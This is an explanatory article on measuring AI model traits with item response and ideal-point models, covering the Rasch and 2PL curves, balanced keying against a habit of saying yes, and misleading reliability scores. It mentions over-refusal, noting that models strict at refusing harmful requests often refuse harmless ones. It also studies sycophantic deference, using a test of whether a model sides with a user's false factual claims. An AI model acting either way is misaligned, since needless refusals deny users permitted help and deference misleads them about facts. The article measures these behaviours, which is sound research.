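# Measuring AI model traits from yes/no items with item response and ideal-point models

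## How yes/no answers become a position on a scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests and questionnaires. Analysts use the recorded answers to estimate a hidden quantity for each respondent, such as arithmetic skill or extraversion, and a few properties of each question. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century. Political scientists later built a close relative, the ideal-point model, which places legislators on a left–right line based on their recorded votes. Over the past ten years, researchers have applied these methods to language models, at first mainly to study the test questions and more recently to measure the AI systems themselves, including traits such as how strictly they refuse requests.

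Item response and ideal-point methods turn a few dozen yes/no answers into one number with a margin of error. That number warrants more suspicion than usual when the answers come from a language model, because the language model may favour the word "yes" whatever the question, and may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Either tendency can produce a seemingly clear score for a trait that the language model does not have.

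In this field, "model" can mean either an AI model or an equation. Below, "respondent" means whoever answers the questions, usually one AI model with a fixed version, settings and system prompt (the instructions that come before every conversation). The equations are called "curves" or "response models".

### The table of answers

The data form a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. An item is one yes/no question or pass/fail task, scored 1 or 0. In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) imagine 100 language models answering 1,000 questions. The usual practice is to average each row and rank the models. They doubt that this measures anything, because a row average comes with no explanation of what produced it. A thermometer reading, by contrast, tells us about temperature because we know how heat moves the mercury.

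A small invented table shows what the average leaves out.

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A and B have the same total but disagree on every item. Whether they should get the same position depends on the items. If items 3 and 4 are so vague that all kinds of respondents answer them more or less at random, A's two 1s are better evidence than B's.

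Real tables have the same problem, and others. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) list the votes of six US senators on five bills from 2005 and 2006. Mitch McConnell, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, voted Yea on all five, so no method could separate them without votes on other bills where they differed. Olympia Snowe voted on only four of the five, which makes her total of three hard to compare with the other senators' totals. A response model can handle the missing vote because it treats each answer separately, so it just has one fewer answer to use.

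### Trait, cut-point and discrimination

The models assume that each respondent has a position θ (theta) on an unobserved scale, the latent trait. Each item has a position b on the same scale, which is the trait level at which a respondent has an even chance of scoring 1. Testers call b the difficulty, but "cut-point" is a better term when no answer is correct.

The simplest response model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, makes the chance of a 1 depend only on the gap between the two:

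P(1) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when the gap is zero and climbs towards 1 as the respondent's position rises above the item's. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how sharply the chance changes near the cut-point:

P(1) = σ(a(θ − b)).

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a respondent at θ = 0 has a 0.50 chance of answering yes. At θ = 1, a(θ − b) is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the chance is 1/1.22, or 0.82. The chance is 0.18 at θ = −1 and 0.95 at θ = 2. With a = 0.5 the curve is much flatter, and a respondent at θ = 1 has only a 0.62 chance of answering yes, so a single answer to that item gives less information about where the respondent stands.

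To estimate a respondent's position, the analyst compares candidate values of θ. For each value, the curves give the probability of each answer the respondent gave. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the full set of answers, and the usual estimate is the θ that makes this probability largest.

Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model, θ enters the probability of a row only through the total, so once the total is known, the pattern adds nothing about θ. Respondents A and B have the same total, so they get the same estimate however hard or easy their items were. Under the 2PL, each 1 counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. If all four items in the table have b = 0, items 1 and 2 have a = 2, and items 3 and 4 have a = 0.5, then A's weighted total is 4 and B's is 1, out of a possible 5. The best-fitting positions are 0.86 for A, −0.86 for B and 1.52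 for C. With equal discriminations of 1, A and B would both be at 0.

Psychometricians have argued for decades over which of the two models to prefer. Followers of Rasch hold that only his model counts as measurement, because it gives the same comparison between two respondents whichever item is used. The ratio of their odds of a 1 is always e raised to the difference of their positions, because b cancels. They would drop items whose discrimination differs from the rest, while the other camp would keep those items and estimate the differences.

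For AI models, the evidence so far favours letting discrimination vary between items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the 2PL to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, standard test sets covering harmful requests, needless refusals and truthfulness. Within every benchmark, the items' estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight, so a plain pass rate on these benchmarks loses information.

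### Choosing between two policies

In the 2PL, a 1 doesn't have to mean a correct answer; it can also mean a Yea vote in a legislature. Suppose a bill would raise a programme's budget from 40 to 60 million. A legislator whose preferred budget, or ideal point, is 55 million is closer to 60 and should vote Yea, while one who prefers 45 million should vote Nay. The cut-point is 50 million, halfway between the two options. Legislators also respond to factors that the scale doesn't capture, so the votes of those near the cut-point can go either way, and votes become more predictable as ideal points get further from it.

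*The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) models a legislator's satisfaction with an option as falling with the square of its distance from the legislator's ideal point, plus a random error for each option. The paper states that this model is equivalent to the two-parameter item response model. One common choice of error distribution gives the logistic curve above, and normally distributed errors give a curve of nearly the same shape. The ideal point corresponds to θ, and the halfway mark between the two options corresponds to b. Discrimination grows with the distance between the options, so a choice between 49 and 51 million sorts legislators poorly, even though it has the same halfway mark as a choice between 40 and 60 million.

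Testing terms such as "difficulty" don't suit bills, so Gerrish and Blei prefer to speak of a bill's popularity and polarity. Polarity can be negative, since low spenders vote Yea on a bill to cut the budget. Test-makers assume that a is positive, because a right answer should never count against a pupil. Questionnaire writers face the same issue, which they call keying, when they decide whether a yes counts towards the high or low end of the trait.

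Psychologists often use "ideal-point model" to mean an unfolding model, in which a respondent is most likely to agree with a statement close to their own position and less likely to agree the further the statement is from it in either direction. Below, the term always means a model of a choice between two options.

Neither tradition's scale has a natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Clinton and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One is to fix the positions of two legislators, such as Kennedy at −1 and Helms at +1. The other is to set the average of the whole chamber to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Under the second convention, θ = 0 means "average for this panel", so a score of 0 for deference to users does not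 mean an absence of deference, and moving to another panel moves the zero. This is a bigger problem with AI than with people because, as Truong and Koyejo point out, the "population" of AI models is whatever set the researchers chose to evaluate.

### Origins

The basic curve goes back to Frederic Lord. In 1952 he used the normal distribution to relate the chance of a correct answer to a latent variable, with parameters a and b for each item, as Sijtsma and Junker (2006) describe in their historical review, *Item Response Theory*. Rasch published his model in 1960. Its formula had already appeared in other contexts, and Truong and Koyejo credit him mainly with requiring that respondents and items be separable. Allan Birnbaum developed the two-parameter logistic form, and Land and Bikel (2026) cite his 1968 work for it in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

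The founding work in politics is *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1985), which estimated the positions of US senators from their votes from 1979 to 1981. Many political scientists had previously used Guttman scaling, which assumes that each bill divides legislators at a single cut-point, with everyone on the same side voting the same way. In the working paper that preceded the article, Poole and Rosenthal (1983) noted that votes without error would show the order of the cut-points but not where the two options on each bill lie, so the analyst needs some error to learn more.

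Clinton and colleagues then introduced Bayesian simulation, which directly describes the uncertainty about every position. For the US House in 1999–2000, a one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9 per cent of 444,326 individual votes. Three years earlier, Jackman (2001) had called the link between roll-call analysis and educational testing well known in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*.

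Land and Bikel trace work on language data from 2016 onward, most of it about the items. In their own study, for example, they fitted a four-parameter extension of the 2PL to the answers of 114 models and looked for items on which stronger models did worse. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent had a wrong answer key. Scales for the AI models themselves have since come into public use. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI fits the same logistic equation to benchmark scores instead of yes/no answers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

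### Three working assumptions

The step from a row of answers to a position rests on three assumptions, and each of them can fail for AI models.

One assumption is that the chosen number of traits, most often one, is enough. Gerrish and Blei's one-dimensional fit to the US House of 2009–2010 got 98 per cent of all votes right, but only 80.0 per cent of those of Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed military engagement abroad. His votes followed a clear pattern that did not fit the left–right line. A single line makes someone whose strong views point in different directions look moderate. The same problem appears on a larger scale in the safety benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the models' positions on the eight benchmarks, one underlying factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance, and they needed three to reach 77 per cent. Models that did well at refusing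 harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch index, use a single number for simplicity but concede that it does not cleanly capture what a model can do.

Even if a single trait fits the answers well, the fit doesn't show which trait it is. Truong and Koyejo adopt a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the answers. If a panel of AI models differed only in how readily they say yes, their answers to items about deference could still fit a single curve well, but the scale would measure their readiness to say yes instead of their deference.

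Multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence, which means that once θ is known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. The assumption applies to respondents at the same trait level. Across the whole panel, answers will still be correlated, because respondents high on the trait tend to score 1 on both items. Suppose a respondent has a 0.5 chance of scoring 1 on each of two items. Under independence, the chance of scoring 1 on both is 0.25. If the second item is a paraphrase of the first and always gets the same answer, the true chance is 0.5, and the analyst has counted one piece of evidence twice. Poole and Rosenthal acknowledged this weakness in their own data, where the same senator will make related errors across a run of amendments on federal funding of abortion. The danger is greater for AI models, since anyone can generate fifty near-copies of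 an item in a minute.

The trait must also stay constant while it is being measured. Sijtsma and Junker treat this as part of local independence and give two human examples. Thirty arithmetic problems in a row teach a pupil some arithmetic, and a personality questionnaire makes people reflect on themselves as they fill it in. With an AI model, a tester can avoid such effects by putting each item in a fresh conversation, where no earlier answer is visible. But a model's position can also change in ways that a person's doesn't. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, a change that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues try to detect by re-estimating the model's position from a 40-item test. And if a new wording or another language shifts all the answers in one direction, the model has in effect changed position between two forms of the same test.

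A person's answer to the same item can vary from one occasion to the next, but a language model at temperature zero, the setting that removes random sampling, often gives the same answer each time. Truong and Koyejo note that this changes how one should interpret a probability model. Poole and Rosenthal had met the same problem with senators, who don't vote at random either. They wrote that their equation makes no assumption about whether anyone really randomises, and that choices need only look random to the analyst. On this reading, a chance of 0.5 means that over many items with the same a and b, the respondent scores 1 on half. Asking one item a hundred times would then give no more evidence about θ than asking it once, if the model always gives the same answer.

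### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In a school test, θ is an ability, but much of what people now want to know about AI models concerns their propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and need for power. The paper cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice as one source that calls for attention to such tendencies.

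A system can be good at a task and still have a propensity that makes its results worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but leans towards one gender. Its allocations are therefore worse than it is capable of producing, and a test of skill alone would not explain why. In the paper's experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted success on tasks better than either did alone.

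They also argue that the 2PL is the wrong curve for propensities. In their view, more ability never hurts, but too little or too much caution can spoil a task, so the chance of success should rise and then fall as caution increases. This is sound as long as a 1 stands for success. If a 1 instead stands for showing the tendency, such as taking the more cautious of two options, then more cautious respondents should always score more 1s, and the 2PL is at least a reasonable start. A high θ then means more of the tendency, whether or not that is good. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the word "ability" for all their scales, which can mislead because one of them measures strictness in refusing.

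A propensity score can also reflect ability. A model that agrees with a user's false claim may be deferring to the user, or it may be unable to tell that the claim is false. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address this by writing items easy enough that a lack of ability doesn't determine the answer.

### An invented example

The remaining calculations use an invented test and one invented respondent, an AI model. The test has 20 items on whether the model defers to a user's mistaken view. In one item, the user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye and asks whether that is right. The model scores 1 if it sides with the user and 0 otherwise. All 20 items concern facts that the model gets right when nobody has offered an opinion, so ignorance alone can't explain a 1. Every item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, and the model's true position is θ = 0.

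A model at θ = 0 has a 0.50 chance of deferring on each item, so its expected total is 10 out of 20. That is a poor result for an assistant, so the zero of the scale should not be read as a neutral point. A model at θ = 1 would defer on about 16 of the 20 items, and one at θ = −1 on about 4. Real tests don't have items this uniform, but the uniformity makes the arithmetic easy, because when all items have equal discrimination, the total contains all the information about θ in the answers. For a total t, the best-fitting position is ln(t/(20 − t))/1.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. A total of 10 gives 0, a total of 12 gives 0.27 and a total of 16 gives 0.92.

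A model whose true position is 0 will not always score exactly 10. If its answers are independent, it has about a 74 per cent chance of scoring between 8 and 12, which corresponds to estimates between −0.27 and 0.27. If yes means siding with the user on half of the items and correcting the user on the other half, a model that answers yes to all 20 items, regardless of what they ask, also scores 10 and has an estimated position of 0.

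## Writing items that separate the trait from a habit of saying yes

A model that always says yes scores in the middle of the invented scale only because yes means siding with the user on half of the items and the opposite on the other half. If yes meant siding with the user on all 20 items, the same answers would put the model at the very top. The item writer chooses what yes means on each item before any model answers, and no later analysis can correct for one-sided items, because a strong trait and a strong habit of saying yes produce the same answers to them.

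### Deciding what a 1 means

Item writing starts with a definition of the trait narrow enough to exclude similar behavior. The facts chosen for the invented test already rule out ignorance as an explanation. Defining the trait as siding with a user's false factual claim also excludes giving way on matters of taste, where there is no right answer.

A 1 then means the model sided with the user, whether it said yes or no. On the Great Wall item, where the user asks, "Is that right?", a yes scores 1, so the item is forward-keyed. Another user writes that goldfish forget everything within three seconds and asks, "Have I got that wrong?" A yes here corrects the user and scores 0, while a no scores 1, so the item is reverse-keyed.

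The scoring rule also has to cover replies that are neither yes nor no. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, and told them to reply only yes or no. Some gave longer replies, and in a sample of 47 of these that opened with "no", a human coder read 24 as refusals or as "it depends". Parikh therefore draws conclusions only from how often models agree. On the goldfish item, a refusal that opens with "no" would count as deference. A tester can avoid this by offering a third answer, such as "can't say", and counting it separately.

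Some wordings can't tell models apart because every model gives the same answer. For this reason, Contreras (2026) avoided "always" and "never" when writing the 240 agree/disagree statements for AI models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Items that ask a model to admit a fault have the same problem. Models uniformly deny doing anything "unnecessarily", so Contreras instead wrote statements about declining requests that others might consider acceptable.

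### Pointing yes in both directions

The table compares a balanced test, in which ten of the 20 invented items are forward-keyed and ten are reverse-keyed, with a version in which all 20 are forward-keyed. A model with a "mild yes habit" answers forward items as if its trait level were one unit higher, and reverse items as if it were one unit lower.

| Respondent | Expected 1s on 10 forward items | Expected 1s on 10 reverse items | Estimated θ, balanced test | Estimated θ, all-forward test |
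|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 10 | 0 | 0 | off the top of the scale |
| Always no | 0 | 10 | 0 | off the bottom of the scale |
| θ = 0, no habit | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| θ = 0, mild yes habit | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| θ = 1, no habit | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 1, mild yes habit | 9.5 | 5 | 0.65 | 2 |

On the all-forward test, a mild habit of saying yes adds a full unit to the score, and the habit can't be detected from the answers. On the balanced test, the two constant responders get middle scores. Only the separate forward and reverse scores show that their answers didn't depend on the items' content, so a tester should report both.

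Balanced keying cancels the habit exactly at θ = 0 but not at θ = 1, as the last row shows. The logistic curve flattens near its ends, so at θ = 1 the habit adds fewer 1s on the forward items than it removes on the reverse items, and the estimate falls to 0.65. Estimating θ separately from each half and averaging the results fixes this. The forward half gives 2, the reverse half gives 0, and the average is the true value of 1.

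The comparison is fair only if the two halves differ only in keying. If all the forward items concern astronomy and all the reverse items concern animals, a difference between the halves may come from the facts. Assigning facts to the two keyings at random helps. Parikh goes further and asks about both options of every choice. If a model agrees that Luna is the better name for the cat and then agrees that Willow is, it shows a habit of saying yes on identical content. However, the answers to two questions about one choice are not independent evidence.

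### Separating trait from bias across a panel

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that language models often agree both that they are extraverted and that they are introverted. They used a 50-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 and recoded the answers to reverse-keyed items so that 5 became 1. They then subtracted each respondent's average on the reverse-keyed items from their average on the forward-keyed items. A program that always strongly agrees gets 5 − 1 = 4. The average for about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people but within the human range, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got 1.5.

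A ranking is based on differences between models, and three models are too few to show whether those differences come mostly from the trait or from the bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, 46 open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and ten proprietary. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured risk preference through questionnaires and choices between gambles, and 1,507 people had also completed those.

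They describe each answer with a simple equation:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + c + noise.

Here θ is in the units of the answer scale, m is the midpoint (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The respondent's response bias is c, which is positive for a lean towards the high end of the scale and negative for a lean towards the low end. In a choice between gambles, c is a lean towards one label or position, so the risky gamble must be option A in some problems and option B in others.

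Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Before any recoding, a respondent's average answers to the forward items (F) and the reverse items (R) are

F = θ + c and R = 2m − θ + c.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving for the two unknowns gives θ = m + (F − R)/2 and c = (F + R)/2 − m. A model that averages 4.0 on items like "I worry about things" (F) and 3.6 on items like "I keep my cool" (R) has a trait estimate of 3.2, close to the midpoint of 3, and a bias of 0.8. The measure Sühr and colleagues used is twice c.

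The same two equations give a test for a whole panel. Multiplying out the covariance of F and R across respondents leaves four terms. The two that mix θ and c have opposite signs and cancel, so

Cov(F, R) = Var(c) − Var(θ).

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages and the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. This holds even if trait and bias are related. If they are independent, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(c), and the correlation between them is

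ρ = (Var(c) − Var(θ)) / (Var(c) + Var(θ)).

Adding 1 and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

(1 + ρ)/2 = Var(c) / (Var(θ) + Var(c)).

For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found ρ = +0.68 among the models and −0.82 among people. The bias share is therefore (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84 for models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 0.09 for people. The share for models is uncertain because the sample had only 56 of them, and the 95 per cent interval for ρ implies a share between about 0.76 and 0.90. The other four personality traits gave similar results. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people.

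Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, but the bias share is still above three quarters. Language models handle negation badly, so they might have misread reverse items that contain "not". But when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse items without negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08.

The bias share describes the differences between respondents, not how biased any one of them is. If all the models in a panel had the same trait level, the share would be close to 1 even if each model's bias were slight. Here, the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait, and their biases were also larger than people's.

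Among the open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, bias shrank only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones, against 0.09 for the average human profile. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, perhaps because the training data contain more about personality tests.

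### Why high reliability is no evidence of a trait

Researchers who give a questionnaire to language models often defend the scores by reporting Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of a test's internal consistency. For k items whose answers, after recoding, have an average correlation of r̄ between pairs, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Differences in the trait can produce this pattern, but if "yes" always counts toward the trait, so can differences in how readily respondents say yes.

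Suppose the models in a panel are equally deferential and differ only in how readily they say yes, so that their answers to any two items correlate at 0.6. On 20 forward-keyed items, alpha is 12/12.4, or 0.97. On the balanced test, recoding flips the answers to the 10 reverse-keyed items. The 90 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.6, but the 100 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. The average correlation is about −0.03, and alpha is −1.6. If the panel differed only in deference, with the same correlation of 0.6 between recoded items, alpha would be 0.97 on both tests.

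Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to near zero, and alpha reached −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, so it predicted almost completely how reliable an instrument would look. Among people, the correlation was −0.41. People also show some response bias, and reverse-keyed items may measure the trait slightly less well, but people's answers remained consistent on balanced instruments.

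How the researchers asked the questions made little difference to the correlation. It stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten combinations of conditions, which included showing earlier items, reversing the order of the answer options and reading the models' answer probabilities directly.

A few reverse-keyed items are not enough to separate a trait from a habit of saying yes. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) built two 24-item scales for language models, each with four reverse-keyed items, and reported alphas between 0.82 and 0.94. A scale keyed this way would have an alpha of 0.89 in the imaginary panel whose models differ only in their yes habit, so these alphas alone can't show that the scales measure anything more. The scales probably do measure more, because they correlate at only 0.27, and a general lean towards yes would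 raise scores on both.

A balanced set of items can also lose its balance during selection. About half of the statements Contreras wrote were reverse-keyed, but selecting the best items statistically left two of the five final scales with very few reverse-keyed items, and Contreras advises treating those two scales as one-sided. Selection procedures favour items that correlate with the rest, and a habit of saying yes strengthens the correlations among items with the same keying. A tester who drops weak items should therefore do so separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and keep equal numbers of each.

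### Whether models lean towards yes or no

In survey research, acquiescence is people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, and one common estimate of its size is about 10 per cent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected AI to show the same tendency but reported a bias towards "no". Braun gave five models 7,595 classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, each in five phrasings. The neutral phrasing offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". The others included "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

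In English, all five models answered "no" to the "agree" version 29 to 187 per cent more often than they chose the second label in the neutral version. Four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they chose the second label, even though "no" now meant agreeing. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

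However, the baseline for the "disagree" version is questionable. In that version, "no" corresponds to the first label, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with how often the model had chosen the first label. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, had chosen it for 2,915 of the 3,394 English questions but said "no" only 1,390 times, which is too few. The other four models also said "no" too rarely.

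Comparing the forward and reverse versions of a question avoids the need for the neutral version. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of "do you agree" and "do you disagree", so half of its answers to the two versions should be yes. In Braun's English counts, yes makes up 60 to 65 per cent of these answers for the four open-weight models and 49 per cent for GPT-4o, so by this measure the four lean towards yes and GPT-4o leans neither way. The neutral version also always listed the same label first, so a tendency to pick the first option could have distorted that baseline. Parikh similarly criticises Braun's design for running in one direction, which means it can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree. Braun's data do firmly establish that rephrasing a question changes the answers of all five models.

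Models may not all be biased in the same direction. In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models leaned towards the high end of the answer scale and others towards the low end, so subtracting the same correction from every model's score would make some scores worse. Each model's correction has to come from the test being scored, because a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A lean towards yes can also have several sources, because a yes/no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page (Huang, 2026, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*).

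### How far the finding reaches

Meyer and colleagues used instruments written for people, and items such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life. A model with stable dispositions might have none that apply to these items and answer out of habit instead. Items about things models do may produce less bias. Contreras reports gaps of at most 0.22 between the forward and reverse items of a scale, though that figure isn't directly comparable with Meyer and colleagues' results.

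They also ran every model at temperature zero, though they think random sampling probably wouldn't change effects this large. Braun's models ran at temperature 1 and still changed their answers with the phrasing. This supports that view for response bias in general but doesn't confirm the 81 to 90 per cent.

The proprietary models are a more serious gap, because they are the ones most people use. Meyer and colleagues tested only ten and treat the results as descriptive. These models still showed a positive correlation between forward and reverse averages, though a weaker one than the open-weight models did. Huang later tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations and found at least one kind of response bias in every configuration, so the problem persists in stronger models. It is still unknown how much of the difference between the strongest models comes from bias.

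Even with more data, balanced keying cancels only a bias that ignores the content of the items. A model that has learned to present itself as calm will agree that it keeps its cool and deny that it worries, so it will get a low neuroticism score. A clear negative correlation between forward and reverse averages therefore shows that the respondents' answers follow the content, which a trait score requires, but a model may still behave differently from how it describes itself.

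Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions, and one of them had already found evidence of stable differences with another method. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is. They separated the variation in 74.9 million ratings into four sources: agreement among the models, each model's general lean towards high or low numbers, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. A model's departures from the consensus on one scale were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other scales than from those of other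 models. Rating words is very different from deferring to a user, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour. But they show that models can differ in stable ways that a general lean towards one end of the scale doesn't explain.

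## Choosing the response curve

Balanced keying keeps a tendency to say yes from being mistaken for the trait, but the score still depends on the curve that links θ to the answers. Four left-wing members of the US Congress scored near the centre of the House with one curve and at its left end with another, even though the votes were the same. The 2PL suits items on which more of the trait always makes a response of 1 more likely, but some items need a curve that rises and then falls.

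### From distances to the 2PL

The budget example placed the cut-point halfway between the two options. A few lines of algebra show why, and where discrimination comes from. Suppose that yes leads to an outcome at ζ (zeta) on the scale and no to an outcome at ψ (psi). Clinton and colleagues give a respondent at θ these two utilities, or degrees of satisfaction:

U(yes) = −(θ − ζ)² + error

U(no) = −(θ − ψ)² + error

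The respondent picks the option with the higher utility. Leaving the errors aside, the difference is

U(yes) − U(no) = (θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)(θ − (ζ + ψ)/2).

The θ² terms cancel, so the difference is a straight line in θ, and the chance of a yes can only rise or only fall as θ increases. The line crosses zero at the midpoint, (ζ + ψ)/2. If the errors follow an extreme-value distribution with spread s, the chance of a yes follows the 2PL with b = (ζ + ψ)/2 and a = 2(ζ − ψ)/s. When the yes position ζ is below the no position ψ, a is negative and the item is reverse-keyed.

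The items of the invented test have a = 1.5 and b = 0. An item has these values if siding with the user is at 0.375, correcting the user is at −0.375 and s = 1, since the options are 0.75 apart and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Options at 0.75 and −0.75 with s = 2 give exactly the same curve, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the answers alone. Low discrimination may therefore mean that the options are close together, or that something unrelated to the trait, such as awkward wording, makes the answers noisy.

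Squared distance is a convenient choice but not the only one. NOMINATE, the program that grew out of Poole and Rosenthal's work on the Senate, uses a bell curve instead:

U(option) = β exp(−w(θ − option)²/2) + error,

where β sets the height of the bell relative to the errors and w sets how narrow it is. Near the respondent's own position, the bell and the squared distance have almost the same shape. Far away, the bell flattens out towards zero, so a respondent a long way from both options finds them about equally bad. With options at −1 and 1, β = 4, and w and s both 1, a respondent at θ = 1 has a 0.97 chance of choosing the upper option under the bell curve and 0.98 under squared distance. At θ = 4 the chances are 0.51 and practically 1.

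NOMINATE keeps legislators and options between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of its bell-shaped utility curve. Clinton and Jackman (2009) explain in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* that NOMINATE and the 2PL usually give nearly identical positions. They typically differ at the extremes, where the bell curve gives less weight to an out-of-character vote. Clinton and Jackman doubt that votes alone could show which utility is correct. For AI models, this is a reason to use the simpler 2PL and to treat the exact scores of the most extreme models as approximate.

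### Adding parameters

A response curve with more parameters needs more data. With n respondents, m items and d traits, the model of Clinton and colleagues has nd + m(d + 1) parameters. A panel of 56 AI models answering 20 items yields 1,120 answers, from which the 2PL estimates 96 parameters and a two-trait version estimates 172. The Rasch model has only 76 because it has no separate discriminations, which is a practical advantage in a small panel. Real items do differ in discrimination, as the eight safety benchmarks showed, but estimating each discrimination poorly can do more harm than using a single value that is slightly wrong for all of them.

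Educational testers often add a floor c and sometimes a ceiling d:

P(1) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The three-parameter model (3PL) has only a floor, c, and the four-parameter model (4PL) has both a floor and a ceiling, d. On a question with four options, a pupil who knows nothing has about a 0.25 chance of choosing the right one, so a curve that falls to zero would be wrong. With c = 0.25 and d = 1, b becomes the value of θ at which the chance is 0.625, halfway between floor and ceiling, instead of 0.5.

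The ceiling allows for slips. Suppose a model at θ = 3 fails an easy item with a = 1.5 and b = −2. The 2PL gives this failure a probability of about 0.0006, so it lowers the estimate of θ sharply. With a ceiling of 0.98, the probability is about 0.02, and the failure lowers the estimate much less. Slips are common in benchmarks, where a model can give the right answer in the wrong format or be graded against a wrong answer key.

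A guessing floor is harder to interpret on an attitude item, which has no right answer to guess. On a deference item, a floor of 0.2 would mean that even a model with no tendency to defer sides with the user a fifth of the time. The most likely cause is response bias. If a model ignores the question and says yes on a fifth of the items, and follows the 2PL on the rest, its chance of scoring 1 is 0.2 + 0.8σ(a(θ − b)) on forward-keyed items and 0.8σ(a(θ − b)) on reverse-keyed ones. The same bias therefore looks like a guessing floor of 0.2 on the forward-keyed items and a slip ceiling of 0.8 on the reverse-keyed ones.

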